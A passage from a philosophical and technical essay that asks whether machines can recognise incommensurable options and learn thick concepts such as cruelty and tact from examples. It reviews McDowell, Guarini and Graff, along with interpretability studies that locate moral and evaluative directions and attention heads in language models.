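A program that used only the middle row would rate A and B equal and A+ better than B. A program that instead calls a letter better only if it scores higher at every permitted weight would match the reader's verdicts. It ranks A+ above A, because A+ is more honest and equally warm, but it doesn't rank either of them against B, which beats both at a weight of 0.3 and loses to both at 0.7.

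The program also avoids both of Wang's objections to the Pareto front. A letter D, rated 3 for honesty and 2.2 for warmth, is more honest than B but less warm, so if these were the only two letters, both would be on the front. But D scores 2.44 to B's 2.40 at a weight of 0.3, and 2.76 to B's 1.60 at 0.7. Both scores change linearly with the weight, so D is better than B throughout that range. Two letters tie at every weight only if they have the same honesty and the same warmth, so the program can distinguish a tie from a case where its formulas rank the letters differently.

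This method can represent any transitive ranking with gaps. For each letter X, we can define a scale that gives a letter 1 if it is at least as good as X and 0 otherwise. If P is at least as good as Q, then P scores at least as high as Q on every scale, because the ranking is transitive. If P is not at least as good as Q, then P scores 0 on Q's scale, while Q scores 1. So P is at least as good as Q exactly when it scores at least as high on every scale.

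These scales contain only ones and zeros, so averaging them over uncertain outcomes would not mean much. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved a stronger result for preferences among lotteries, which are options with known chances of various outcomes. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) describes their theorem, which gives the exact conditions under which a set of utility functions can represent an incomplete ranking. In such a representation, one lottery is at least as good as another if its average utility is at least as high according to every function in the set. The ranking must be transitive and continuous, and mixing the same chance of a third lottery into two others must not change how those two compare.

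Incommensurable options therefore can't each be valued with a single number, but numbers can still represent their value. Wang's argument that optimisers cannot identify such options applies to programs with one set of weights, and his own proposal shows how to build a program that can identify them.

One drawback of this method is that the range from 0.3 to 0.7 has sharp ends. With honesty fixed at 3, a letter with a warmth of 2.14 is unranked against B, but raising its warmth to 2.15 makes it better than B. The reader's judgment is unlikely to change at exactly that point. Someone also has to choose the range or learn it from people's answers.

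We also can't tell from the range why the program leaves A and B unranked. If the reader is ignorant, one weight in the range is correct and she doesn't know which. If "better" is vague, each weight is one way to make it precise. If the letters are on a par, each weight may be one that a reasonable person could adopt. If they are incomparable, the weights may be only a way to record which comparisons fail. The scores are the same in all four cases, but on Chang's view the program may flip a coin unless the letters are on a par.

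Wang gives two differences between his proposal and robust optimisation, an existing technique for choosing when the right weights are unknown. The first is that robust optimisation uses a continuous range of weights, whereas his proposal uses a set of separate formulas. With weighted sums, this doesn't change which letter counts as better, because the two ends of the range already determine that. The second difference, which still applies, is that robust optimisation assumes there is a correct set of weights and his proposal does not.

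### Do language models find choices hard?

Language models can write about hard choices without any of this machinery. Wang concedes that an advanced model may well describe a difficult decision as hard and explain which option is better in which respect. He also accepts that his argument about optimisers may not apply to language models, since they generate text and do not optimise over real options. He thinks a model that recommends Lisbon is playing the part of someone making a decision, since it won't eat the seafood or save any money itself.

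He adds that even if we treat language models as making decisions, no study has shown that they can identify options as incommensurable. The economic experiments he reviews assume that a model either prefers one option or is indifferent. Studies of dilemmas test what models choose when principles conflict, but principles can also conflict when the options are equal or one is clearly better.

Two papers from later in 2026 come close to addressing the question. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, lists of people's preferences and asked for fair or stable ways to match or allocate things. The models did no worse when the lists left options out. This tests reasoning about other people's incomplete lists, so it doesn't show whether a model itself finds any options incommensurable. *Multiple latent orderings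 better predict language model preferences* (2026) makes the claim in its title, which would fit a model that has several scales, but would also fit one that inconsistently switches between rankings when the wording of a question changes.

Researchers could run the small-improvement test on a model's choices. Suppose a model picks A over B in half of the trials and A+, a slightly improved A, over A in 90%. By the Bradley-Terry formula, A and B have the same score, so the model should also pick A+ over B in 90%. If it picks A+ over B in only 56%, its choices don't fit that formula with a single score for each option.

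But a model could produce such a result without treating the options as incommensurable. If it picked a weight on honesty at random between 0.3 and 0.7 for each comparison, it would choose A over B half the time, A+ over B about 56% of the time, and A+ over A every time. A model that was unsure of the correct weight might behave like this. So Wang is right that we cannot tell incommensurability from uncertainty by looking at choices alone. The same is true of people's choices, which is why researchers also ask people what they think. A model can answer such questions too, but it may only repeat what people usually say about hard choices.

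### Choosing after reasons run out

Wang's remaining objection is that a machine could not resolve a hard choice even if it identified one. He uses "resolve" to mean coming to prefer an option through deliberation, without learning anything new about the options. Sartre's student might do this by reconsidering what matters most to him, which would make him a somewhat different person. Some programs already modify their own objectives, but Wang argues that they do so by procedures that people designed for human purposes.

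A program with several scales could do something that looks similar. Suppose it has letter A+ and swaps it for B, which its rule allows because neither is better. It then discards every weight at which A+ scores higher than B, leaving only weights on honesty below about 0.48. At all of these, B scores higher than A, so the program won't swap B for A. Without this step, it could swap A+ for B and then B for A, ending up with a worse letter than it started with, like the student who takes the dangerous passage.

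This would make the program's later choices consistent with its first but would not give the program a reason for the first. Chang's philosopher commits to intellectual excitement and chooses philosophy because of that commitment, whereas the program picks B and adjusts its weights afterwards. The program could instead narrow its weights before choosing, but it would then need a reason to keep the low weights on honesty rather than the high ones.

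Whether machines should be able to do this is a separate question. Wang warns that an AI system free to revise its objectives might adopt harmful ones, and that people may want to keep some decisions about values for themselves. Chang recommends asking a human, which a chatbot writing a condolence letter could do by showing its user both drafts, but a car that has to brake within a second would have no time to ask. Wang accepts an arbitrary pick in minor cases, such as choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona, but Chang would object to a coin flip even there.

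A machine might still be able to make value judgments even if no machine can resolve such choices. A person who says that neither of two letters is better, and that they are not equally good, has already judged them. Her judgment of the letters can be complete even if she can't then decide which one to send.

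## Can a machine learn concepts such as cruelty and tact from examples?

Every formula for the two condolence letters used a reader's ratings of honesty and warmth. A machine that evaluates letters by itself has to find those qualities in the text, and engineers usually train it with examples. In 1981 the philosopher John McDowell published an argument that seems to imply that this cannot work, though he was not writing about machines. He was attacking the view that someone who calls an act cruel detects a non-evaluative feature of the act and adds a negative attitude to it.

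### McDowell's outsider

Croom explains in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein’s Rule-Following Considerations* that, on the view McDowell attacks, people could master a thick concept without evaluating anything. The concept's descriptive part would determine what it applies to, and the attitude it expresses would make no difference.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* illustrates McDowell's argument with the word "chaste". If everything insiders call chaste shared some plain feature that nothing else had, an outsider with no grasp of the sexual morality behind the word could notice that feature by watching them and predict what they would call chaste next. McDowell thinks she clearly could not, so he concludes that there is no such feature. Bernard Williams accepted the argument. He allowed that an anthropologist need not share the insiders' morality,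 but thought she must at least "grasp imaginatively" what the word is for.

Examples make it plausible that the outsider would fail. The philosopher Margaret Little, quoted in Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context*, lists kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party as possible ways of being cruel. A doctor who causes pain during a spinal tap is not being cruel. Tact is just as varied, as Roberts points out in *Shapelessness and the Thick* (2011). Slipping out of a conversation unnoticed can be tactful, and so can staying and drawing attention to oneself. Interrupting is usually impolite, but it may be tactful if it saves the speaker from a blunder. An outsider who had seen only quiet exits would have no reason to expect an interruption to be tactful.

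### Do cruel acts have anything else in common?

Most philosophers accept supervenience, the claim that two acts cannot differ in cruelty unless they also differ in some non-evaluative way, such as who got hurt or why. McDowell points out that this does not require all cruel acts to share a non-evaluative feature. Suppose we list ten acts, each with a different non-evaluative description, and the first, fourth and seventh are cruel. Supervenience holds for this list even if the three cruel acts don't resemble one another, because each of them differs in some non-evaluative way from every other act on the list.

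Roberts calls an evaluative concept shapeless if no non-evaluative classification matches it. If cruelty is shapeless, cruel acts would still share their cruelty, but nobody could pick out the same acts in non-evaluative terms. Inventing a new word would not help, because there would be no non-evaluative feature for it to name. According to Roberts, McDowell meant this to apply to thin concepts such as "good" as well as to thick ones.

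Shapelessness would explain why the outsider fails, but Roberts describes another possible explanation, which draws on work by Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka. On their account, tactful acts are good because of certain plain properties, perhaps ones connected with concern for other people's feelings, but the meaning of "tactful" does not specify which. A fixed set of properties makes acts tactful, but people find these properties too hard to detect directly and have to evaluate the act instead. The outsider would then almost certainly fail even though there was a pattern to find.

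Roberts says that nobody has a conclusive argument for or against shapelessness, and that McDowell did not claim to have one. If there is no plain pattern, a machine cannot find one however many examples it processes. But if the pattern exists and is merely too complicated for a human outsider to see, a program that compares millions of cases might find it.

### Two replies to McDowell

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in 2000 that the acts we call cruel must have a pattern in common. Children hear a limited number of acts called "cruel" and then apply the word to new acts, mostly in agreement with other people. If there were no common pattern, it would be a mystery how anyone learned to do this.

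A follower of McDowell can reply that the pattern exists but is evaluative. The acts are all cruel, and children who grow up caring about other people's suffering learn to notice this. But a child has no sense organ for cruelty and must judge from sights, sounds and words. Something in her must therefore connect these with her verdicts, and a limited upbringing must be enough to establish the connection. McDowell could accept this and add that the connection depends on human reactions such as sympathy, so that the cases look alike only to someone who has those reactions. In that case, Jackson, Pettit and Smith have shown that creatures with suitable reactions can learn the concept from examples, but not that a machine without those reactions could.

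Väyrynen makes a different objection. He accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that outsiders cannot predict how insiders will use an evaluative word, but he denies that this is special to evaluation. It seems impossible to say what all painful experiences have in common without using the concept of pain, yet "painful" is not an evaluative word on his view. Philosophers have struggled to define even "horse" and "red". Biologists classify parts of organisms by their structure, and the same structure may develop even when a gene is missing, so their categories need not match any list of genes and molecules. Väyrynen argues that if shapelessness is true of "cruel", it is probably true of many ordinary words as well.

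Programs learn to recognise horses in photographs, although nobody has defined a horse in terms of dots of colour. If "cruel" is hard to define for the same reasons as "horse", that difficulty is no special reason to expect machines to fail to learn it. McDowell might welcome the comparison, since he thought that even continuing a series of numbers depends on inclinations that people acquire in training. But computers continue such series correctly without a human upbringing. So even if a concept depends on human practice, a machine may still be able to apply it as people do.

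### Stating a rule and learning a function

McDowell also defended uncodifiability, the thesis that no set of rules captures what a good judge would conclude in every case. He wrote that applying any rules mechanically, however subtle they were, would seem wrong in some cases. Drawing on Martha Nussbaum, the philosopher Joris Graff (2024, *Ethics and Information Technology*) supports this thesis by arguing that rules can cover only features that recur, while what we owe a friend depends partly on a shared history that no other friendship repeats. Jonathan Dancy defends particularism, the stronger view that moral reasoning needs no principles.

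A program may be able to learn which acts are cruel even if nobody can state the rule for cruelty. People cannot state the rule by which they recognise a friend's face, yet programs learn to recognise faces. A rule can also be easy to state but hard to learn. Neural networks often struggle to learn the rule "say yes if the number of 1s is odd" from examples when the strings of 0s and 1s are long, because changing any one digit reverses the answer.

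In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010), the philosopher Marcello Guarini calls a standard surveyable if it is short and simple enough for people to reason with consciously. A principle that filled 1,000 encyclopaedia volumes would not be surveyable, but a computer might still be able to use it. He estimates that the 200 million lines of code in one operating system of the time would fill about 1,000 volumes. The billions of adjustable numbers in a large language model also amount to a rule that nobody can survey.

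Such a rule can partly answer Nussbaum's point about friendship, since its features have to recur but their combinations do not. A preference model can score a letter about a friendship unlike any other because it computes the score from words it has processed before in other arrangements. But it cannot take into account relevant history that is missing from the text.

Supervenience implies that there is a function that gives exactly one verdict for each complete description. This function exists even if cruelty is shapeless, since it could be an enormous table of cases, but its existence does not guarantee that anyone can learn it.

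Suppose we describe acts by ten features, each either present or absent. There are then 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible acts, and 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to sort them into cruel and not cruel. If a learner receives the correct verdicts on 100 acts, 2⁹²⁴ ways of sorting still fit those verdicts. Any other act is cruel in exactly half of these. The examples alone therefore give no guidance about a new act. To make a prediction, the learner has to favour some ways of sorting over others, for instance by treating acts alike if they share most of their features.

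Defenders of learned scores can therefore accept that nobody will ever write down the rule for cruelty. They only have to show that a program can learn to give the right verdicts, which requires it to generalise in roughly the same way people do.

### Guarini's networks

Dancy responded to Jackson, Pettit and Smith by suggesting that neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without principles. Guarini built small networks to test this suggestion. In each of his cases, Jack or Jill either kills someone or allows someone to die, and the description adds motives and consequences from a list of 14.

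The network processes a case one phrase at a time, with each phrase encoded as eight numbers. A layer of 24 units combines these numbers with a stored copy of the layer's previous state, which lets the network keep track of earlier phrases. A single output unit learns to produce 1 if the act is permissible and −1 if it is impermissible. Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others. Training went much faster when he gave a target verdict at each stage of a description, and some networks could not learn when he gave verdicts only on complete cases.

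Guarini then examined how the trained network's 24 units represented all 326 cases. The permissible and impermissible cases separated neatly along the direction in which the cases varied most. Graff reports that an earlier network of Guarini's, trained on the moral intuitions of 60 college students, extended them to new cases "with some accuracy".

Guarini's network ordered cases by similarity, although he had not trained it on which cases were similar. He had trained it to classify letting someone die to escape an imposed burden as permissible, and it classified killing for the same purpose as impermissible. Yet by one measure of distance, one such killing was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones. He thinks this helps explain how an analogy can lead people to reconsider a verdict.

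Guarini disagrees with Dancy about what such a network has learned. "Killing is wrong" could be a total standard, which condemns every killing, or a contributory standard, on which killing always counts against an act but something else, such as self-defence, may outweigh it. Dancy rejects both kinds. Guarini accepts that how much a killing matters may vary with the circumstances, but argues that it always counts against the act, and that contributory standards describe the network's behaviour well. A network may therefore behave as if it followed moral principles even though none are written into it.

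The experiment is inconclusive because the training method may have favoured Guarini's interpretation. Training a network on verdicts about incomplete descriptions could encourage it to treat killing as a mark against an act before any motive is given. The experiment also does not test shapelessness. A phrase such as "freedom from an imposed burden" is already an interpretation of the situation, much as the ratings in MedEthEx were, so the network does not have to work out whether a burden was imposed. The 14 motives and consequences are also far less varied than Little's examples of cruelty.

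### Gluten-free bread

Graff accepts that neural networks can represent patterns too complex for written rules, but he objects to how they generalise. Like Wittgenstein, he stresses that people can continue any finite set of examples in indefinitely many ways, as the calculation with ten features illustrates. People mostly continue them in the same way because they share what Wittgenstein called a form of life. They have similar bodies and upbringings, so they tend to find the same things painful, funny or alike. When an adult tells a child that an act was wrong, she may also ask how the child would feel in the other person's place, and her tone of voice shows how serious the matter is. Graff thinks machines lack this background and learn only from labels.

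In Graff's example, a care robot looks after a forgetful patient who must not eat gluten. From examples, the robot learns to step in when the patient tries to order bread. Then gluten-free bread goes on sale. A person would understand that the aim was to protect the patient from gluten and would let him have the new bread. The robot may have learned only to react to things that look like bread, in which case it would interfere with his choice for no good reason. Graff compares this to how image classifiers may mislabel a panda as a gibbon after a change to the image that makes no meaningful difference to human viewers.

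Graff argues that training the robot on more examples may not be enough, because moral situations are harder to record than photographs. They may depend on shared memories or on how someone speaks, and society changes in ways that no one can anticipate when collecting the data. He concedes that a machine could in principle do the right thing as often as a good person, but concludes that we could not reliably know in advance that it would. This claim is weaker than McDowell's and easier to defend.

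Part of Graff's case fits language models poorly, because they learn from more than labels. Their training text is full of people explaining why something was cruel and asking one another how they would feel. Graff says we cannot ask a neural network to imagine a situation from someone else's point of view, but chatbot users can now do this. They can also tell the chatbot that the new bread contains no gluten. Graff could answer that a chatbot's sensible reply is weaker evidence of understanding than the same reply from a person, since the chatbot may be reproducing how people talk. His point about social change is harder to answer, because no training text can describe what has not happened yet.

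### The nice teenager and the wise adult

In *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, Groff and Symons grant for the sake of argument that engineers could train a machine to behave as well as a nice teenager, responding acceptably in most ordinary situations. They deny that it could have practical wisdom (Aristotle's *phronesis*), the ability to see what to do in a particular situation, including when to break a rule. On their reading of Aristotle, people do not exercise this ability by following rules or by generalising from past cases.

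Groff and Symons's examples are mostly conflicts between values. In one, you have promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day, but breaking the promise would let you hear a band you have always wanted to see live. A nice teenager might insist that a promise is a promise, while a wise adult can judge how much each consideration matters. In medicine, respect for individual patients may matter most in one decision and fairness across the population in another. Groff and Symons ask how a machine trained on both principles could tell which to apply. They suggest that if it needed a third set of examples to decide, the ability it learned from those might itself need ranking against others.

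This regress doesn't start if the original examples include verdicts on conflicts. MedEthEx used four such cases to learn when a patient's autonomy should prevail over harm and benefit. A preference model learns some trade-off between honesty and warmth from people's choices between letters that differ in both. The machine doesn't need a separate set of examples to learn these trade-offs, though they may be unwise or may suit only cases like those in the training data. Groff and Symons also cite Sparrow, a 2022 DeepMind chatbot that they say could not decide between conflicting rules, but this shows a limit of only one early system.

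They also argue, more generally, that although a rule for acting wisely can be as short as "do what the wise person would do", no program could work out what it requires in every situation. But if a wise person gives the same verdict whenever two situations share all their non-evaluative features, her verdicts are a function of those features, and the question is again whether a machine can learn that function from examples.

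Experience makes people wiser, which would be hard to explain if past cases were no guide to what is wise in a new one. Groff and Symons can reply that experience develops a power that people already have and machines lack. Their conclusion then depends on Aristotle's theory of powers. They acknowledge this, and say that little in their argument would be conclusive for a Kantian or a utilitarian.

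### What should happen in unfamiliar cases?

Unfamiliar cases are a better test than routine ones, because a trained program might do well on routine cases whichever of these philosophers is right. Not all of them wrote about machines, but their views suggest different expectations for unfamiliar cases.

| View | What to expect from a trained program in unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|
| McDowell | It fails when new cases resemble old ones only in being cruel or tactful, unless it has some grasp of the evaluative outlook |
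| Jackson, Pettit and Smith | It can succeed if it picks up the pattern that people pick up |
| Väyrynen | It has no more trouble with "cruel" than with comparable non-evaluative words such as "painful", as far as shapelessness is concerned |
| Graff | It may succeed, but some of its errors will be bizarre and hard to foresee |
| Groff and Symons | It copes while habits and general principles are enough, but fails when values conflict or it should break a rule |

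A good test would use cases where appearances are misleading. Interrupting a speaker to prevent a blunder looks rude but is tactful. Slipping quietly out of a conversation looks tactful, but it isn't if it leaves a shy friend alone with someone who is bullying him. A program that had learned only what tactful behaviour usually looks like would get both cases wrong.

The Delphi researchers ran a similar test by adding context to simple acts. Delphi's verdicts shifted in the same direction as people's, even when only a few words changed, which is evidence against the view that training on examples teaches a model only the surface features of an act. The test is less informative about Graff's worry because its situations involved familiar things such as bears and children, whereas gluten-free bread was new to the robot.

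Delphi also seems to have learned much of what it needed from ordinary text, before it trained on labelled verdicts. The people who wrote that text share the evaluative outlook. They use words such as "cruel" to accuse and to apologise, and they argue about whether the words apply. A language model trained on their writing may therefore have learned what people care about when they use "cruel", so it would not refute McDowell by applying the word correctly to new cases. The model is closer to Williams's anthropologist than to McDowell's outsider or to an insider who grew up among people and suffered cruelty, although it is controversial whether a model can grasp anything imaginatively.

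A more direct test of McDowell's claim would need a thick concept that does not occur in the training text. Researchers could invent a community with its own word of praise and write plain descriptions of acts that its members would or would not praise. One copy of a model would receive only the labelled descriptions, while another would also receive an explanation of what the community cares about. If the explanation helped with unfamiliar cases far more than extra examples did, this would support McDowell's view that one has to understand the point of a concept to apply it to new cases. If the copy without the explanation did equally well, he could still reply that it had inferred the point using what it had learned about people's concerns from human writing.

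## What happens inside a language model when it evaluates?

Engineers design a reward model to output a score, but an ordinary language model outputs only a probability for each possible next word. If it places acts on anything like a scale, the scale must be somewhere in its hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes while predicting the next word. Researchers can look for one by reading these numbers, or by changing them and checking whether the output changes.

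### The moral direction

In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) made an early attempt to read a scale from a model. They used a version of BERT, Google's language model, that turns each sentence into a single list of numbers, called its embedding. We can picture each embedding as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where sentences with similar meanings are close together.

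The researchers chose 54 verbs, including positive ones such as "smile", negative ones such as "murder" and neutral ones such as "go". They put each verb into ten questions, such as "Should I smile?" and "Is it okay to smile?", and averaged the ten embeddings. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points is most spread out. Since only the verb changed, they expected this direction to run from bad to good, and called it the moral direction.

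To score a new phrase, the researchers projected its embedding onto the direction by multiplying each number in the embedding by the corresponding number in the direction and adding the products. In two dimensions, a direction of (0.6, 0.8) and an embedding of (0.5, −1) would give 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5. The score is a weighted sum, like the last step of a preference model, but nobody trained the weights on verdicts. People's values entered mainly through the choice of verbs. The researchers then rescaled the scores so that "kill people" got −1.

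For comparison, 29 students and 234 online participants answered yes or no to questions such as "Should I steal money?" An action scored 1 if everyone said yes and −1 if everyone said no. BERT's scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the students' scores and 0.79 with the online participants', where 1 is a perfect correlation.

| Phrase | BERT | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
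| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Harming people | −0.9 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Stealing | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

The direction separates killing time from killing people, so it doesn't depend on the verb alone. It also picked the more acceptable of two statements in 84% of pairs from the ETHICS dataset. One pair contrasts shooting at a paper target with shooting at a person. But the direction gives eating meat the same score as stealing.

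The human scores, like the gaps between a preference model's scores, reflect how many people agreed, not how strongly they felt. For example, about 85% of the online participants said no to stealing and about 80% said no to harming people. A high correlation with these scores therefore doesn't show that the direction measures degrees of wrongness.

The moral direction accounted for only about a quarter of the variation among the 54 verbs, and finding it requires starting with verbs that clearly differ in value. When Schramowski and colleagues started from randomly chosen verbs instead, the resulting direction matched people's answers moderately or not at all.

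In *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022) repeated the procedure in Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English and German. In models they had trained further to represent whole sentences, the correlations with people's answers ranged from 0.74 to 0.86. Without that training, most models failed. Even the better models relied heavily on single words. Two of them scored "Traitors like you!" as positive, probably because of "like you", and one gave a positive score to "Pures Gift", German for "pure poison". The method also scores every sentence, including those that have nothing to do with morality.

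A more basic limitation of projection is that researchers can compute a score from a model's embeddings even if the model uses nothing like that score to produce a verdict. To find out whether the model uses such a score, they have to intervene in it.

### Copying one head at a time

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) did this in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* with 14 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Each model has between 1 billion and 14 billion adjustable numbers, which anyone can download.

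Suppose a model has to continue the text "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". The text concerns morality, requires a judgment of someone's conduct, and contains the word "morally". A part of the model that makes "justified" more likely than "wrong" could be responding to any of these features. To separate them, Liga and colleagues wrote pairs of phrases in which one version is better than the other by a particular standard.

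| Standard | Example (better / worse version) | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | Comforting / mocking a crying child at the playground | 80 |
| Prudential (one's own interests) | Inspecting / forgetting the tent before the first camping trip | 37 |
| Etiquette | Greeting / avoiding the host when you arrive at a party | 22 |
| Aesthetic | Trimming / hacking the hedges in front of a historic mansion | 24 |
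| Epistemic (quality of evidence) | Verifying / trusting a surprising statistic before citing it | 24 |
| None (descriptive) | The harvest after a season of steady rain / severe drought | 40 |

Five annotators, who didn't know which standard each pair was meant to illustrate, rated 242 pairs. The researchers kept the 227 pairs on which at least four annotators agreed with them about which version was better and which type of standard the pair illustrated. The annotators also rated how far each pair was a moral matter, from 0 to 3. The moral pairs averaged 2.8, and the prudential, etiquette, aesthetic and epistemic pairs averaged 0.2.

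The researchers gave each model two sentences, one calling a sunny day at the beach good and the other calling a flat tire bad, followed by a phrase and either "is morally" or "is". They added up the probabilities the model gave to 14 positive words, such as "right" and "acceptable", and subtracted the total for 14 negative words, such as "wrong" and "unacceptable". The difference between the results for the two versions of the phrase shows how strongly the model favours the better one.

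They then looked for the attention heads behind this preference. These components bring information from earlier words in a text to later ones, and Llama-3.2-1B, one of the smaller models, has 512 of them. The researchers used activation patching: they ran the model on "Mocking a crying child", but replaced the output of one head with its output for "Comforting a crying child". If the answer moved towards "right", that head carried some of the difference between the versions. They repeated this for every head and expressed each effect as a share of the total. If one head moves the answer by 0.06 and the movements from all the heads add up to 1.2, its share is 5%.

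In an earlier search on other moral pairs, the researchers had picked the ten heads in each model that seemed most specific to morality. They had compared the moral pairs with neutral ones, for example about the weather in Paris, which could easily have misled them. In Llama-3.2-1B, 442 of the 512 heads had significantly larger effects on the moral pairs than on the neutral ones. But when the researchers compared moral pairs with pairs about other standards in the same wording, the average effect was only 1.03 times as large on the moral pairs.

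On the new pairs, the ten heads were not specific to morality. With the word "morally", their share on moral pairs was 1.00 times their share on pairs about prudence, etiquette, aesthetics and evidence. Without the word, the ratio was 0.90, and the heads still carried four to five times the share of ten randomly chosen heads, so they were not merely responding to the word.

Removing these heads also weakens the models' evaluations. Liga and colleagues removed them by replacing each head's output with its average, so it no longer varied with the phrase. The preference for the better version fell by about a fifth on moral pairs and slightly more on pairs about other standards. They then tested 400 scenarios from ETHICS, half acceptable, such as training an enormous dog to shake hands, and half unacceptable, such as smothering a crying baby. Removing the ten heads reduced the difference between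 the two groups by 37 to 39% in the median model, depending on the prompt, while removing ten random heads reduced it by only 1 to 3%.

The evidence is weaker when the answer is not an evaluative word. When the models chose between "Option A" and "Option B", only about half of them did worse after losing the ten heads than after losing any of the random sets. The models also completed raw text rather than answering as chatbots. Much larger models, or models that reason at length before they answer, may evaluate differently.

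### Good, or only good for someone?

If a model uses one learned scale for every kind of value judgment, the same change in its hidden state should make quite different things seem better to it. Liga and colleagues also tested this. They took the average hidden state for the better versions of the pairs about prudence, etiquette, aesthetics and evidence, and subtracted the average for the worse versions. They added the resulting direction to the hidden state while the model read other pairs. In all 14 models, this made the answers more positive for moral, other normative and descriptive phrases.

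The researchers changed the answers by moving the hidden state along the direction, which is better evidence of a scale than a correlation with human ratings. But anything that made positive words more likely after every phrase would have the same effect. The experiments that removed the heads are more informative, because they shrank the difference between better and worse versions.

The heads also respond to more than conduct. In a follow-up experiment, Liga and colleagues wrote pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person and nobody's conduct is at issue, such as "Winning the raffle at the village fair" and "Losing the raffle at the village fair". Language models, rather than the annotators, checked these pairs. Without the word "morally", the ten heads carried the same share on these pairs as on pairs about prudence or etiquette. With it, their share on these pairs was somewhat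 smaller.

Calling a raffle win good is a value judgment, but not a moral one. The result fits the idea of a general scale from bad to good, but it counts against calling the heads a moral faculty. It also leaves open whether the heads carry anything more than pleasant and unpleasant associations, since "winning" and "comforting" sound pleasant, while "losing" and "mocking" do not.

To help determine whether the heads carry a phrase's associations or a verdict on what happened, researchers could use phrases in which the two conflict. For example, they could copy the heads' output from the model's run on "winning the raffle with a forged ticket" into its run on "losing the raffle with an honest ticket". The model's answer should become more positive if the heads carry associations and more negative if they carry a verdict.

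Even then, the results would apply mainly to thin concepts. Nearly all of the 28 answer words are terms such as "good", "wrong" and "unacceptable", so the experiments don't show how a model decides that an act is cruel or tactful.

### Where do the attributes come in?

To judge a case by detecting its attributes and weighing them, a model needs both a scale and a representation of what is good or bad about the case.

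The models represent which standard is at stake. When Liga and colleagues gave them a few examples and then a phrase followed by "is a matter of", the models chose the annotators' standard 81 to 92% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This information has a small effect on moral verdicts. In the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, the researchers removed the direction associated with moral words from one layer's hidden state. In seven of them, the preference for the better version of moral pairs fell by 2 to 11%, and the preference on other pairs fell less or not at all. The information may have a larger effect than this test measured, because it is present in many places. A simple classifier could identify the standard from the output of ten random heads as accurately as from the ten important ones.

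Two nearly identical acts on the same topic can fall under different standards. Forgetting to fasten your child's seatbelt was labeled a moral matter, while forgetting to fasten your own was labeled a prudential one. In 23 such comparisons, a classifier trained on the main pairs picked out the moral version 90% of the time. The models' verdicts often depended more strongly on the harm when someone else would suffer it.

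Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for finer distinctions within morality in 14 models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. They used moral foundations theory, which holds that people's moral judgments draw on concerns about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. To find a direction for each concern, they took a model's average hidden state across about 200 short scenarios and subtracted the average for scenarios about other concerns or mere social norms. They then tested these directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled.

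All five concerns had a distinguishable direction in every model trained only to predict text, before any chatbot training. The separation from social norms was modest, between 0.16 and 0.71 standard deviations. Adding a concern's direction to the hidden state made the model endorse that concern more strongly in a questionnaire. The effect was regular in 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern.

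Yu and colleagues take this as support for the view that morality has several dimensions rather than coming down to harm alone. But their method makes a shared dimension hard to see, because subtracting the average for breaches of social norms from the average for cruel acts largely cancels out whatever the two have in common, such as being bad.

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) compared moral sentences with neutral ones and found that six moral concerns have separate directions that share a common part. He measured their alignment by cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was 0.26, against 0.013 for a set of non-moral concepts. The study covered three models with at most about 7 billion parameters and used only 32 sentence pairs to find each direction. He notes that the common part might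 reflect emotional content rather than morality.

There is some evidence that models detect what kind of consideration a case involves, and better evidence that they have a general pathway from bad to good. The step between them, which gives each consideration its weight, is harder to find. Reblitz-Richardson came closest, using 300 dilemmas, such as a nurse breaking protocol to give a dying patient a painkiller. The directions for these dilemmas lay partly in the plane of the two conflicting concerns (care and authority in the nurse's case), but mostly outside it. He concludes that the model represents the tension itself rather than a settled verdict. However, he found the directions by separating dilemmas from neutral sentences, which a model can do without favoring either concern. To find the weights, researchers would have to strengthen one concern inside the model and measure how much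 its verdict on the dilemma changes.

### Do people have separate moral machinery?

A model that uses the same attention heads to evaluate mocking a child and hacking at a hedge may still be making moral judgments as people do. Psychologists disagree about whether people have separate mental processes for morality.

The developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel argued that moral judgment is a domain of its own. People distinguish moral from conventional wrongs by how serious the wrong is, how widely the rule against it applies and whether that rule depends on authority. For example, calling a teacher by her first name would be fine if she allowed it, but hitting a classmate would still be wrong. Others, including the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, treat moral judgment as one use of a broader capacity for evaluation. On their view, a shared pathway for moral and other evaluations would make language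 models more like people.

Even if Turiel is right, the ten heads don't show that models are fundamentally different from people. His distinction is about how people treat two sorts of wrong, and they could treat them differently while using much of the same machinery for both. Yu and colleagues cite brain-imaging studies consistent with this, in which different moral concerns activate overlapping areas but produce distinguishable patterns. The parallel with models is loose, because brain scans record activity but don't show what would happen if some of that activity were removed.

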